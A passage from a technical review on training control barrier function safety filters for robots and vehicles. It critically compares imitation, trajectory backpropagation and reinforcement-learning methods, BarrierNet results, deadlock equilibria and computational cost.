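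A one-step loss also ignores the effect of the gain on later states. Let the vehicle start 10 m from the wall and always drive as fast as the filter allows, so that its speed is alpha h(t) with h(t) = 10e^(-alpha t). At any given distance, a higher gain means a higher speed. At any given time, however, the derivative of the speed with respect to the gain is

h(t)(1 - alpha t),

because a higher gain has already brought the vehicle closer to the wall. With alpha = 0.5, the vehicle is 1.35 m from the wall after 4 s. The one-step sensitivity there is +1.35, and the sensitivity along the whole run is -1.35.

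Backpropagation through a simulated trajectory includes both effects. A program simulates the run, computes the loss over the whole trajectory and applies the chain rule backwards through every time step, including the filter at each one. Ma et al. and Chen et al. both train their filters this way. This method needs no expert, but the dynamics and the loss must be differentiable.

It also needs many filter evaluations. Chen and colleagues average the cost over 512 starting points and simulate in steps of 0.02 s, which makes 25,600 evaluations for each second of motion. With several obstacles, every one of these would be a QP to solve and differentiate. They avoid this by merging the M barrier functions into one:

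h_merged = -(1/β) ln(e^(-β h1) + ... + e^(-β hM)).

The merged function is a smooth approximation of the smallest h_j. It never exceeds that smallest value and falls below it by at most ln(M)/β, so every state it classifies as safe is safe. Merging leaves a single constraint, so the closed-form filter applies again, but it is somewhat more conservative. In the experiment with five elliptical obstacles and the four sides of a rectangular workspace, β was 5, so the merged function could be up to 0.44 below the smallest h_j.

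Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, does not need to differentiate the real system or its cost. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues use the controller's own planning problem as the estimate. V(s) is the lowest cost the controller can plan from state s, and Q(s, a) is the lowest cost when the first control must be a. After each step, they compute the temporal-difference error

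τ = L + ζ V(s') - Q(s, a),

where L is the cost observed in that step, ζ is a discount factor and s' is the next state. They then change the parameters in proportion to τ times the gradient of Q.

For a decay rate γ at one planned step, that gradient is -λh, where λ is the multiplier of the barrier constraint. The gradient is zero when the constraint is inactive and, for a given multiplier, proportional to h, as in the closed-form filter. But τ measures prediction error rather than performance. If a step's cost is higher than the controller predicted, the update lowers γ, because a tighter constraint raises the predicted cost. It does this whether or not more caution would have helped.

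Each training step requires solving three planning problems: one for the control to apply, one for Q(s, a) and one for V(s'). Dzhumageldyev and colleagues explore by adding a random term to the objective rather than to the control, so exploratory controls remain subject to the barrier constraints, apart from any slack.

Sabouni and colleagues treat the filter's parameters as the actions of a reinforcement learning agent. At every time step, a network outputs the gains and the cost weights, a model predictive controller uses them to compute the control, and the agent receives a reward. The network can be trained with any actor-critic algorithm, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they are. Because the controller is treated as part of the environment, neither the controller nor the reward has to be differentiable, and the reward can include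 a fixed penalty for a collision.

Sabouni and colleagues chose this design because they consider backpropagation through a planning problem computationally demanding and generally intractable. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues reply that the method needs more samples without those gradients, though they did not compare the two experimentally. The agent has to learn by trial and error how the filter's parameters affect the control, which could be derived from the filter's equations. For example, when the filter is inactive, changing a gain cannot affect the control, but the agent still receives rewards that vary for other reasons and has to average out that variation.

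| Route | What it needs | Optimizations | Derivatives it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step imitation | Controls from an expert | One per recorded state | Corrected control at one state |
| Simulated trajectory | Differentiable dynamics and cost | One per simulated step, or none with a closed form | Filter and dynamics at every step |
| Q-learning | A planning model and observed costs | Three per step | Optimal value of the plan |
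| Parameters as actions | Observed rewards, and more samples | One per step | None through the filter |

### Caution in the policy or in the filter

When training adjusts the policy and the gain together, different pairs can produce the same behaviour. Take the vehicle 4 m from the wall again:

| | Nominal speed | Gain | Speed limit | Corrected speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold policy, cautious filter | 4 m/s | 0.5 | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
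| Cautious policy, permissive filter | 2 m/s | 2 | 8 m/s | 2 m/s |

Two different pairs of policy and filter can produce the same motion in every state. A policy that always asks for 4 m/s, behind a filter with a gain of 0.5, drives the same way as a policy that asks for the lower of 4 m/s and 0.5h, behind a filter with a gain of 2. A loss that depends only on the vehicle's motion is therefore the same for both pairs, however much data there is.

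The two pairs still behave differently if the policy fails. If a sensor fault makes the policy command 8 m/s at 4 m, the cautious filter limits the vehicle to 2 m/s, while the permissive one allows the full 8 m/s. Staying within the permissive filter's limit from there would require braking at 16 m/s², more than ordinary brakes can deliver.

Whether the policy or the filter ends up providing the caution depends largely on where training starts. In this example, the filter's gain alone determines the corrected speed when the filter intervenes, and the policy alone determines it otherwise. At 4 m, the gradient therefore goes entirely to the gain if the policy is bold and entirely to the policy if it is cautious.

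With several controls, the training signal is split by direction between the policy and the filter's parameters. If a robot moves in a plane beside a wall, an active filter sets its speed towards the wall, and the policy sets its speed along the wall. The policy's gradient then has no component towards the wall, as *SAFTER* (2026) shows for a filter of this kind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to action aliasing, in which the filter corrects many unsafe nominal controls to the same control. A policy that outputs 50 m/s towards the wall gets the same result as one that outputs 5 m/s, so the exact gradient does not push it towards a lower speed. According to *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this can leave the optimization stuck indefinitely.

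Markgraf and colleagues compared differentiating through the filter during training with treating the filter as part of the environment. When the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic would assign the same value to all the aliased controls, so the gradient would vanish there too, but an imperfect critic can still provide a useful gradient. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when training differentiated through the filter. With suitable penalties added, differentiating through the filter matched or beat the other approach in a range of tasks.

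The usual penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the nominal and corrected controls. *CBF-RL* (2025) also includes a penalty for filter interventions in its reward. Such a penalty breaks the tie between the two pairs. With a weight of 1, the penalty at this state is 4 for the bold policy and 0 for the cautious one, so training makes the policy itself more cautious. If the gain is trainable too, training can also reduce the penalty by raising the gain until the filter stops intervening. For the bold policy, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the gain is -16. The penalty should therefore update only the policy's weights.

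Another solution is to train only the gains or only the nominal controller. Ma and colleagues keep the nominal controller fixed, so any change in caution must come from the gains. In BarrierNet, one network outputs both the nominal control and the gains, which makes the learned gains hard to interpret. The gain p1 falls when the constraint becomes active, and Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the filter adapts to its surroundings. But p1 has no effect on the loss before the constraint becomes active, so the higher value the network outputs until then may be arbitrary.

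### The cost of differentiating through large filters

Running a filter during training can take a lot of computation, even without derivatives. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with 4,096 parallel simulations of 10 steps each, or 40,960 corrections per round. *CBF-RL* used a single constraint, for which the closed form suffices, because solving QPs numerically at this scale was impractical. The newer paper computes explicit solutions for several constraints, and its method is faster than a QP solver by a margin that grows with the number of obstacles.

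Backpropagation requires extra computation to differentiate each solution. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier end-to-end methods typically handled at most 16 state dimensions. Its largest problem has 100 quadcopters and three obstacles, with 1,200 states and 400 controls. Each update simulates 32 runs of 50 steps, and the filter corrects the control at every step.

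Operator splitting breaks each QP into simple operations and repeats them until the result stops changing. An extra variable for each constraint measures how far the control is from violating it. One operation sets negative values of these variables to zero, another restores the equations that link them to the controls, and a gradient step moves the result towards the nominal control.

Differentiating that result exactly requires solving a large linear system. Jacobian-free backpropagation avoids this by differentiating only the last repetition. For m controls, c constraints and W network weights, this reduces the computation per time step from the order of (m + c)³ + (m + c)²W to (m + c)W. With one constraint for each pair of quadcopter and obstacle, the largest problem has 300 constraints, and its network has 604,432 weights. For that problem, the formulas give a reduction by a factor of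 about 700, ignoring constants.

Li and colleagues compared their method with CVXPY Layers, a widely used software library that differentiates through the optimality conditions. For 100 quadcopters, their method used 1.6 GB of main memory and 2 GB on the graphics card, while CVXPY Layers needed 33 GB of main memory and exceeded the card's 16 GB limit. Training with CVXPY Layers also failed for 30 quadcopters, even after the researchers relaxed the constraints to make the QPs easier to solve.

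On smaller problems the exact gradients often did better. With six vehicles under acceleration control, CVXPY Layers reached a final cost about 20 times lower, where cost measures the distance from the targets. With 50 vehicles under direct velocity control, it had lower costs throughout and used less graphics memory (122 MB compared with 565 MB). Li and colleagues themselves say that CVXPY Layers is often sufficient for small problems.

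They prove that their approximate gradient still reduces the loss, under several assumptions. One is that the constraints are linearly independent at every state. This cannot hold in one of their test cases, a single vehicle with two controls and three obstacles, but training converged there too.

All of this work trains only the policy network's weights, through the filter, and keeps the class-K functions and their gains fixed. The results therefore do not show that gains can be trained at this scale, and the approximation would give the gains a different gradient from the exact one. For the vehicle approaching the wall, the exact derivative of the corrected speed with respect to the nominal speed is 1 when the filter is idle and 0 when it intervenes. With the step size of 0.5 that Li and colleagues use, differentiating only the last repetition gives 0.25 in both cases, so the policy receives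 a training signal even when the exact gradient is zero. The same approximation gives a derivative of h/2 with respect to the gain in both cases, so training would change the gain even in states where it has no effect on the vehicle.

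## Training the filter to imitate an expert

A filter that learns by imitation usually copies either an optimal controller too slow to run on the machine or a safety filter that an engineer has tuned by hand. In both cases, training adjusts the gains to match the expert's caution near the boundary of the safe set.

### How the expert's caution sets the gain

The vehicle in the earlier example drives toward a wall and controls its own speed, so the filter limits its speed to alpha h. If the policy always asks for top speed, the filter alone determines how fast the vehicle goes. Training then settles on a gain of 0.5 if the expert drives at 0.5h, or 2 if the expert drives at 2h.

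Few experts slow down in exact proportion to distance. One that brakes at a constant 4 m/s² and stops at the wall drives at 8 m/s from 8 m away, 4 m/s from 2 m away and 2 m/s from 0.5 m away. Copying those speeds requires gains of 1, 2 and 4. The best constant gain, by least squares over the three states, is 1.07, because the most distant state has by far the strongest influence on the gradient. With that gain, the vehicle moves at 0.53 m/s when it is 0.5 m from the wall, about a quarter of the expert's speed. A network that computes the gain from the distance could match all three speeds, which is an argument for BarrierNet's observation-dependent gains.

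The loss constrains the gain much less when training also adjusts the policy. If the policy copies the expert perfectly, every gain of 4 or more gives zero loss in this example, so imitation sets a lower limit on the gain but no upper limit. The controller then learns the expert's caution only to the extent that the policy copies it.

In *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems*, Xiao and colleagues trained a network to overtake using 200 ten-second trajectories from an expert, a model predictive controller. The network received 100 distance readings from a laser scanner, and they tested it in 100 scenarios with heavy sensor noise. The trained system stayed safe, while a network without the barrier layer collided. The lowest value of the barrier function h in a run averaged 1.3 for the trained system and 4.8 for the expert. Xiao and colleagues count the smaller clearance as a sign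 that the filter is not too conservative. But the expert was supposed to be close to optimal, so the difference is also an imitation error.

For harder tasks, they suggest training the network without the barrier layer first, then training the barrier layer with everything else fixed. This way, the policy can't become more or less cautious to compensate for changes in the barrier's gain.

### Traffic merging with two experts

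In the original BarrierNet paper, Xiao and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate two experts, one more cautious than the other. In the task, cars from a main road and a side road have to merge while keeping a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, and each car balances travel time against energy use. The first expert, an optimal controller, reached the 1.8-second limit after about 6 seconds and stayed there. The second combined optimal control with a barrier function and never reached the limit.

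Xiao and colleagues trained ten models on each expert. With the cautious expert, all ten kept the required gap. With the optimal expert, the gap dipped slightly below 1.8 s. Networks without a filter failed to keep the required gap with either expert, and their behaviour varied more between models.

The paper attributes the dips to behaviour between samples, when the car holds its last control while the situation changes. At h = 0 the gain drops out of the constraint, so the filter has no margin to absorb such an error. A lower gain would have slowed the approach to the limit, but the filter would have copied the expert less closely. The paper's summary table still lists a safety guarantee for BarrierNet, but the guarantee holds only in continuous time.

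Cars trained to imitate the cautious expert did not break the rule, but there was much less reason to imitate this expert, because it already computed its controls in less than 0.01 s, as fast as the trained network. Imitation saved time only with the optimal expert, and the cars trained on that expert broke the rule.

The learned gain fell as the constraint became active. To copy the optimal controller exactly, the gain would have to rise, because it must be at least as large as -h'/h, which grows without bound whenever h reaches zero in finite time. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the network learned how the expert approaches the limit, where the gain gets little training signal.

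### Navigation, and the choice of fixed gains

The second BarrierNet experiment compared trained gains with fixed ones. A wheeled robot, controlled through turning and acceleration, had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 6 m. The training data were 100 trajectories to different destinations. The baselines were a plain network and the differentiable filter of Pereira and colleagues, in which training adjusts the nominal control but not the gains.

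The plain network hit the obstacle. Both filters avoided it, but BarrierNet stayed close to the expert's path, while the fixed-gain filter swung wide and its controls jumped abruptly near the obstacle. When Xiao and colleagues enlarged the obstacle without retraining, both filters still avoided it, and BarrierNet again stayed closer to the expert's path.

The plain network followed the same path whatever the obstacle's size because its only inputs were the robot's state and destination. The learned gains came from the same inputs, so they could not respond directly to the obstacle's size either. The filters kept the robot safe around larger obstacles because of the barrier function h, which includes the obstacle's radius, and not because of the training.

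In the third experiment, a robot controlled through its acceleration moved in three dimensions around an obstacle shaped like a rounded cube. BarrierNet avoided the obstacle, but a plain network did not. BarrierNet's controls were less accurate here, which the paper attributes to the more complicated constraint. The experiment did not include a fixed-gain filter for comparison, so the result supports using a filter but doesn't show whether training its gains helps.

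In both navigation experiments, the expert was a safety filter built with Xiao and Belta's method, in which the designer chooses the gains. A fixed-gain filter with the expert's gains would have allowed every control in the training data. The baseline took a wider path because its gains were stricter, and a search over two gain values might have closed the gap. Xiao and colleagues concede that the baseline's barrier functions "may not be properly defined", so that its constraint becomes active too early.

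*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) shows how much the choice of gain can matter. It compares a learned barrier function with a higher-order CBF whose first gain, p1, is fixed at one of four values. Each setting is tested in 288 runs that start at high speed.

| Filter | Collisions, robot under acceleration control | Collisions, aircraft, from starts inside the protected set |
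|---|---|---|
| Fixed, p1 = 0.5 | 101 of 288 | No such starts |
| Fixed, p1 = 1 | 86 of 288 | 0 of 24 |
| Fixed, p1 = 2 | 52 of 288 | 26 of 138 |
| Fixed, p1 = 4 | 24 of 288 | 84 of 235 |
| Learned barrier function | 47 of 288 | 0 of 70 |

The robot has half as many collisions with the learned barrier function as with the lowest-gain fixed filter, but twice as many as with the highest-gain one. A comparison against only one gain could therefore have favored either method. For the vertical takeoff and landing aircraft, a high gain enlarges the protected set to include starting states from which the aircraft then crashes. The best gain depends on the machine, so a fair comparison requires searching for the fixed filter's best gain on each one.

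### Driving from camera images

In all these experiments, the filter received the state of the system or accurate measurements of it. In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used images from a car's front camera instead. From each image, a network estimates the car's speed, steering angle and position in the lane, as well as the location of an obstacle. The network derives the nominal acceleration and steering rate from these estimates and also outputs the gains.

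The expert was a model predictive controller with access to the true positions. The team expanded about two hours of real driving footage to around 400,000 images using VISTA, a simulator that generates new views from recorded footage. The loss covered both the estimates and the final controls so that limited data would be enough.

| Simulated obstacle avoidance | Crash rate | Smallest clearance |
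|---|---|---|
| Network without the barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| With the barrier layer | 28% | 0.55 m |
| With the barrier layer and true obstacle positions | 3% | 0.61 m |

The filter roughly halved the crash rate, and most of the remaining crashes came from errors in the estimates. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position were the most harmful, since that position largely determines which side the car should pass on. The paper suggests that the last 3% came from sampling and from differences between the filter's model and the simulated car.

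The researchers also drove a full-size Lexus on a snow-covered test road, mostly with virtual obstacles that software added to the camera image. In one run, the network alone failed to avoid a car ahead, and the version with the barrier layer steered around it. The paper shows individual trajectories from these drives but no crash rates.

Like the three-dimensional experiment, this one did not include a fixed-gain filter for comparison, so the tables do not show how much of the benefit came from the filter itself and how much from training its gains. Two networks trained for the same task produced different gain curves as the car passed an obstacle, as one would expect if the loss only partly determines the gain.

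### Later barrier layers

In *ABNet*, Xiao, Wang and Rus (2024) tried to make the controls steadier by averaging the outputs of several BarrierNet layers, which they call heads. Each head has its own last gain, but all heads share the earlier gains in the chain and therefore protect the same set. Because the constraint is linear in the control, if each head's control satisfies it for that head's gain, the weighted average of the controls satisfies it for the weighted average of the gains. For example, two equally weighted heads with last gains of 0.5 and 2 produce a control that meets the constraint for a gain of 1.25. With ten heads, the simulated car passed the obstacle without a crash in all 100 runs, even with 50% noise added to the images.

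A later version of *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the model a closed form. Wong, Xiao and Rus note in *PoSafeNet* (2026) that this form handles at most two constraints at once. PoSafeNet handles more by correcting the control for one constraint at a time, ending with the most important. Each correction uses the closed-form filter, so a solution always exists, but a later correction can undo an earlier one. The designer therefore has to specify which constraints take priority. Training fits one constant gain per constraint together with the policy.

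The expert in PoSafeNet's navigation test was again a hand-designed filter, and the training set had 184 trajectories. In 100 noisy runs around three obstacles, PoSafeNet never violated a constraint, and its faster version needed 0.28 s of computation per run, compared with 7.5 s for BarrierNet. In simulated driving it never crashed, but the car was outside its lane 20% or 37% of the time, depending on the version. Wong and colleagues say that their safety proof may not cover the driving task, because its constraints can conflict.

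PoSafeNet differs from BarrierNet in several ways, so its results do not show which change helped. They do suggest that a constant gain can be enough for these tasks.

Both research teams, which share two members, also tested BarrierNet against the fixed-gain filter of Pereira and colleagues:

| Test | Source | Fixed gains | Trained gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle: average lowest h | Xiao and colleagues | 47.8 | 8.0 |
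| Robot arm: average lowest h | Xiao and colleagues | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Driving: crashes | Xiao and colleagues | 4% | 3% |
| Driving with noisy images: crashes | Xiao and colleagues | 1% | 23% |
| Three obstacles, no slack: runs in which the QP always had a solution | Wong and colleagues | 78% | 44% |
| Three obstacles, with slack: the same | Wong and colleagues | 100% | 83% |
| Robot arm with joint limits, with slack: lowest h | Wong and colleagues | -14.8 | -4.1 |
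| Driving with lane limits: crashes | Wong and colleagues | 0% | 100% |

With a single obstacle, both filters were safe, and the trained one was much less conservative. For an obstacle with a radius of 6 m, these values of h would mean that the trained filter passed it at a distance of about 0.6 m and the other at 3.2 m. Yet the average control error was almost the same for both filters, so the trained one did not copy the expert's commands more accurately.

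In the driving test without added noise, the cars mostly braked and stopped in front of the obstacle with both filters, and only about a third got past it. Adding noise sharply raised BarrierNet's crash rate but not that of the fixed-gain filter. Xiao and colleagues blame badly trained barrier parameters, which make violations between samples more serious. BarrierNet computes its gains from the image, so noise can disturb the constraint as well as the nominal control, whereas noise doesn't change a fixed gain.

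Across the two papers, BarrierNet's crash rate in the same simulator ranged from 0% to 100%. The 100% rate occurred when the filter had to enforce lane limits as well as avoid the obstacle. When Wong and colleagues removed the lane limits, BarrierNet stopped crashing but spent 29% of the time outside the lane. The fixed-gain car avoided every crash with the lane limits in place, though it was outside the lane 38% of the time. These differences suggest that the details of the set-up matter at least as much as whether the gains are trained.

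In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) use imitation only to train the nominal controller, on a course without obstacles, so the imitation loss does not include safety. They learn the barrier function separately, using simulated emergency manoeuvres. A state counts as safe if at least one manoeuvre still avoids a collision. They also disturb some of the expert's actions while recording, because the filter will later push the vehicle into states that an undisturbed expert would never visit.

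In simulated racing at 4 m/s, their filter reduced the number of unsafe runs from 12 to 0 on 200 new obstacle layouts, without lowering the success rate. A conventional planner supplied the nominal control in those runs, so the result is evidence for the learned barrier function but not for imitation. A hand-written higher-order CBF filter was unsafe in 29 to 35% of runs, but it relied on a simplified model of the car. As with Pereira's filter, this disadvantage was unrelated to whether the baseline's parameters were learned.

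## Training the filter on task cost or reward

Imitation needs an expert, and a filter that copies one can hardly do better than the expert. Researchers therefore also train filters on the task itself. They run the machine, score the run by distance to the goal, effort or reward, and adjust the filter's parameters to improve the score. Most of these scores don't measure safety, because researchers rely on the barrier constraint for that. A better score is therefore not evidence that the trained filter is still safe, so safety has to be checked separately.

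The studies also differ in what they train. Ma and colleagues train only the gains, while *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a whole filter and a policy, each with its own loss. When a study trains both, an improvement could come from either.

| Study | Trained | Fixed | Loss | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Gains | Nominal controller, h | Squared distance to the goal, slack | Drawn trajectories |
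| Chen and colleagues | Nominal controller, gain, cost matrix | h | Squared distance to the goal | Drawn trajectories |
| Sabouni and colleagues | Class-K function, weights of the planner's objective | Planning method | Reward | Number of infeasible cases |
| Dzhumageldyev and colleagues | Decay rates, in some tests also the terminal cost | h, model, other cost weights | Squared distance and speed, effort, slack | Drawn trajectories, one random seed |
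| Zhang and colleagues | Policy and filter | Definition of harm | Reward for the policy, predicted harm for the filter | Share of safe runs, 4,096 runs per test |

### Gains trained on distance to the goal

In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the fixed nominal controller is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard design that steers towards the goal and ignores obstacles. The loss is the squared distance to the goal, summed over all time steps of an 8-second run, plus the penalty on slack. Training took 100 rounds with 30 random obstacles each, or 3,000 simulated runs.

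The experiments use two point robots that move in a plane. The first is controlled through its acceleration, and the second through the fourth derivative of its position, so the second robot's filter has a chain of four gains. The baseline uses random valid gains, which are untrained but satisfy the same conditions as the learned ones. Each row of the table covers 200 runs, and the ± figures are standard deviations across four groups of 50.

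| Task | Loss with random gains | Loss with learned gains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration control, one obstacle | 26.9 ± 0.7 | 26.7 ± 0.6 | 1% |
| Fourth-derivative control, one obstacle | 34.3 ± 1.1 | 32.2 ± 0.9 | 6% |
| Acceleration control, two obstacles | 62.3 ± 2.3 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 35% |

With one obstacle and acceleration control, the difference is smaller than the spread between groups and may be due to chance. With two obstacles, it is far too large to be due to chance, even though the network was trained only with single obstacles. A likely reason is that the filter intervenes more often with two obstacles, so its gains matter more. When overly strict constraints keep the robot from the goal, the loss also increases at every remaining time step.

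But random gains are a weak baseline, because an engineer would try several values and keep the best. Ma and colleagues do not compare the network with one well-chosen set of constant gains, but they do compare it with gains trained for a single environment, which they treat as the optimum. In two environments with acceleration control, the general network's loss was within 2% of that optimum (26.88 against 26.41, and 25.88 against 25.86). With fourth-derivative control, it was 6% higher in one environment and 1% higher in the other.

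Another test examined whether the network needs information about the obstacle. In a new environment, a network trained with one fixed obstacle had a loss of 36.8, compared with 30.3 for the network trained on many. This supports adapting the gains to the environment, but it is a single example.

Ma and colleagues warn that gains tuned for one environment can violate the safety constraint in another. Their experiments show that trained gains can bring a robot to its goal sooner. However, they report only losses and a few trajectories that go around the obstacles, with no count of violations in the 200 runs, so it is unclear how often the robot stays safe.

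### How a filter can trap a robot

A filter can also keep a robot from ever reaching its goal. Suppose a robot that controls its own velocity has to reach the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1 m is centred at (3, 0). At position (x, y), the nominal controller commands the velocity (-k1 x, -k2 y). When the robot arrives at (4, 0), on the far side of the obstacle from the goal, this command points straight at the obstacle's centre. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle, which here is the whole command. The robot is safe but stops permanently 4 m from its goal, which it would have reached under the nominal controller alone.

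Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium. It does more harm if it is stable, because it then attracts every robot that comes near. An unstable one traps only robots that arrive exactly on it, and the slightest disturbance frees them.

In the example, the equations of the filter show which kind it is. Let θ be the robot's angle around the obstacle's centre, with θ = 0 at the resting point. On the obstacle's edge, with the identity as cost matrix, the angle changes at the rate

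θ' = sin θ (3k1 + (k1 - k2) cos θ).

If k1 = k2 = 1, this is 3 sin θ, so a robot slightly to one side slides further around the obstacle and escapes. If k2 = 5, the controller corrects sideways offsets so strongly that it pulls the robot back. The robot then slides to (4, 0) and gets stuck if it starts anywhere on the edge within 41° of the resting point.

The filter's cost matrix H can change this too. If H has the entries H1 and H2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the resting point is stable when

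k2 > 4k1 H1/H2.

With k1 = 1 and k2 = 5, training can make it unstable either by reducing k2 below 4 or by raising H1/H2 above 1.25. A higher H1 penalizes corrections along the first axis more, so the filter pushes the robot sideways more and stops it less.

The gain alpha does not appear in this condition, and the same holds for any filter with one constraint. When such a filter intervenes, it holds h' at exactly -alpha h. If the robot is at rest while the filter is intervening, h' = 0, so h must be zero and the robot rests on the boundary whatever the gain. The gain does not affect motion along the boundary either, because alpha h is zero there. Changing alpha can change which starting points lead to the trap, but it cannot remove the trap or make it unstable.

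### Removing the traps by training

Chen and colleagues train the nominal controller, alpha and the cost matrix together to remove stable traps. The barrier function stays fixed, and the training method keeps the nominal controller stable at every step. The loss is the squared distance to the goal at the end of the run, plus 0.1 times the integral of the squared distance over the run. A robot stuck 4 m from the goal adds 16 to the loss, plus 1.6 for every second it spends there.

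They tested three safe sets, all with a robot that controls its own velocity in the plane:

| Safe set | False resting points before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside of a disk | Two, one of them stable | None observed |
| Outside of a circular obstacle | One, stable | One, apparently unstable |
| Rectangle with five elliptical obstacles | Three stable, one unstable | Only unstable ones |

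After training, every plotted trajectory reached the goal in all three tests. For the disk and the single obstacle, this is the best possible result with a linear nominal controller. An obstacle always leaves at least one resting point other than the goal, because some robots go around it to the left and others to the right, and there must be a dividing line between them.

Chen and colleagues did not test the three trained parts separately. But alpha cannot change the stability of a resting point, so the improvement must come from the nominal controller and the cost matrix. Training these two does not weaken the constraint. The experiments are therefore good evidence for training both, but they provide little evidence about training alpha.

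The evidence is also visual, since Chen and colleagues inferred the resting points from the shape of the trajectories. The robot stayed inside the safe set in all the drawn runs, but they do not report the number of violations or the lowest value of h. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) still lists deadlock as an open problem for filters of this kind. The three tests do not settle it, because they involve only linear controllers and a robot without inertia.

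### Learned decay rates in model predictive control

In 2023, Chriat and Sun trained a class-K network together with a reinforcement learning policy, using a QP that considers only the current moment. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues object that such a filter can reach states where the QP has no solution before the policy has learned to avoid them. They put the barrier constraints into model predictive control and trained them by Q-learning, partly because a controller that plans several steps ahead can account for an obstacle before the filter has to intervene.

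Sabouni and colleagues combined planning with reinforcement learning in 2024, for automated cars merging from two roads. Their trained controller performed better than controllers tuned by rules of thumb, and its optimization had no solution in significantly fewer cases. Training set both the weights of the planner's objective and the class-K function, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

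The Delft study by Dzhumageldyev and colleagues does allow such a separation, because Dzhumageldyev's thesis reports extra experiments. A point robot starts at (-5, -5) and has to reach the origin, with accelerations of at most 1 along each axis. The cost of each 0.2 s step is 10 times the sum of the robot's squared position and speed, plus its squared acceleration. Training can change the decay rates and, in some tests, the terminal cost, which is the planner's penalty on the last state of its plan.

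The first test had one fixed obstacle and a planner that looked only one step ahead. The researchers chose this short horizon so that the untrained controller would perform poorly. It drove straight to the obstacle and then crept along its edge.

| Controller | Cost before training | Cost after training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal-decay filter with a trained reference rate and penalty weight | 21,712 | 7,156 |
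| Network that outputs the decay rate | 21,892 | 6,627 |
| Reference: plan of 100 steps without a limit on the decay | 5,475 | No training |

Training cut the cost by about two thirds in both cases, but the improvement seems to have come from the terminal cost, which training also changed, rather than from the learned decay rates. When Dzhumageldyev repeated both experiments with a fixed terminal cost, neither controller improved. In the original run, the optimal-decay filter's own parameters had barely changed.

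The planner's equations show why the terminal cost mattered so much. Before training, it weighted distance and speed equally. With a one-step plan, the robot then moves at only about a tenth of its remaining distance per second, because any higher speed would add more to the terminal cost than it removes. Training raised the weight on distance relative to speed, so the robot drove faster. Changing the decay rate could not have achieved this, because a barrier constraint can only restrict motion.

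This also casts doubt on how Dzhumageldyev and colleagues interpret the network's output. They report that the decay rate falls at the start of the run and say this keeps the robot from accelerating too quickly. But h is about 14.3 at the start, and a first step at full acceleration lowers it by less than 2%. The constraint could limit that step only if the decay rate were below 0.02.

The starting value of the penalty weight P, which ties the decay rate to its reference, also mattered. When Dzhumageldyev started from smaller values, training drove P towards zero, so the planner could set the rate almost freely. He therefore started P at 1,000, and it stayed nearly constant during training. The filter stayed close to its reference rate because of this manual choice rather than because of training.

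### Moving obstacles

Learned decay rates have a better chance of helping in the second test. Two obstacles with a radius of 0.7 move back and forth across the robot's path at speeds of 2.3 and 2.0, and a third obstacle blocks the way around them. The planner looks six steps ahead. In the results the thesis shows, the terminal cost was fixed, so only the networks that output the decay rates changed.

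Before training, the robot was inside the first moving obstacle at steps 16 and 17. With an exact model, the constraint prevents this for any decay rate up to 1, so the controller must have used slack. After training, the robot slowed down earlier and passed the obstacle safely. The decay rate for that obstacle had fallen by a few hundredths from about 0.5, which made the constraint slightly stricter.

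Both kinds of network learned to avoid the collision:

| Controller | Task cost | Task cost plus slack penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6,067 | 15,194 |
| Recurrent network | 5,923 | 14,026 |
| Recurrent network, trained for longer | 6,734 | 6,734 |
| Reference: plan of 100 steps | 4,933 | Not applicable |

The first two controllers still rely on slack, even though the robot no longer hits anything. The third uses no slack and takes a longer route. Its task cost is higher, but its training loss, which includes the slack penalty, is less than half that of the others. Dzhumageldyev notes that lowering the learning rate earlier preserves the solution with slack. Whether the final controller satisfies its own constraints can therefore depend on when training stops.

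The recurrent network needed about 170 fewer training episodes than the ordinary one, out of a maximum of 3,000, and its task cost was 2% lower. Both results come from one random seed and one arrangement of obstacles, and Dzhumageldyev calls the difference in training time preliminary.

The thesis also found that in runs of 150 steps, the networks' gradients were close to zero except between steps 8 and 16, when the barrier constraint was active. As with the closed-form filter, the steps where the constraint was inactive, about 94% of each run, gave the networks almost no training signal for the decay rates.

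### Separate losses for the filter and the policy

Zhang and colleagues do not train the filter on reward. Their filter is a network that receives the state and the nominal control and outputs a correction. It has no class-K function or gain, and it needs no model of the machine. A second network, the safety critic, predicts the peak harm that will follow a given control if the machine acts as safely as possible afterwards. Harm is positive in unsafe states and increases as the machine moves further into the unsafe region.

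The filter's loss for a state s and a nominal control u_nom is

||u - u_nom||² + λ max(0, Q(s, u) + δ),

where u is the corrected control, Q is the harm that the critic predicts and δ is a margin. The first term keeps corrections small. The second penalizes controls that the critic considers unsafe, with a weight λ that grows during training. If every control leads to some harm, the same loss steers the filter towards the least harmful one.

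The policy learns from reward alone, using a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The filter stays fixed during each policy update, and the reward depends on the corrected control, so the policy learns to work with the filter. The reward can influence the filter's weights only indirectly, through the policy, which determines the states and controls the filter is trained on.

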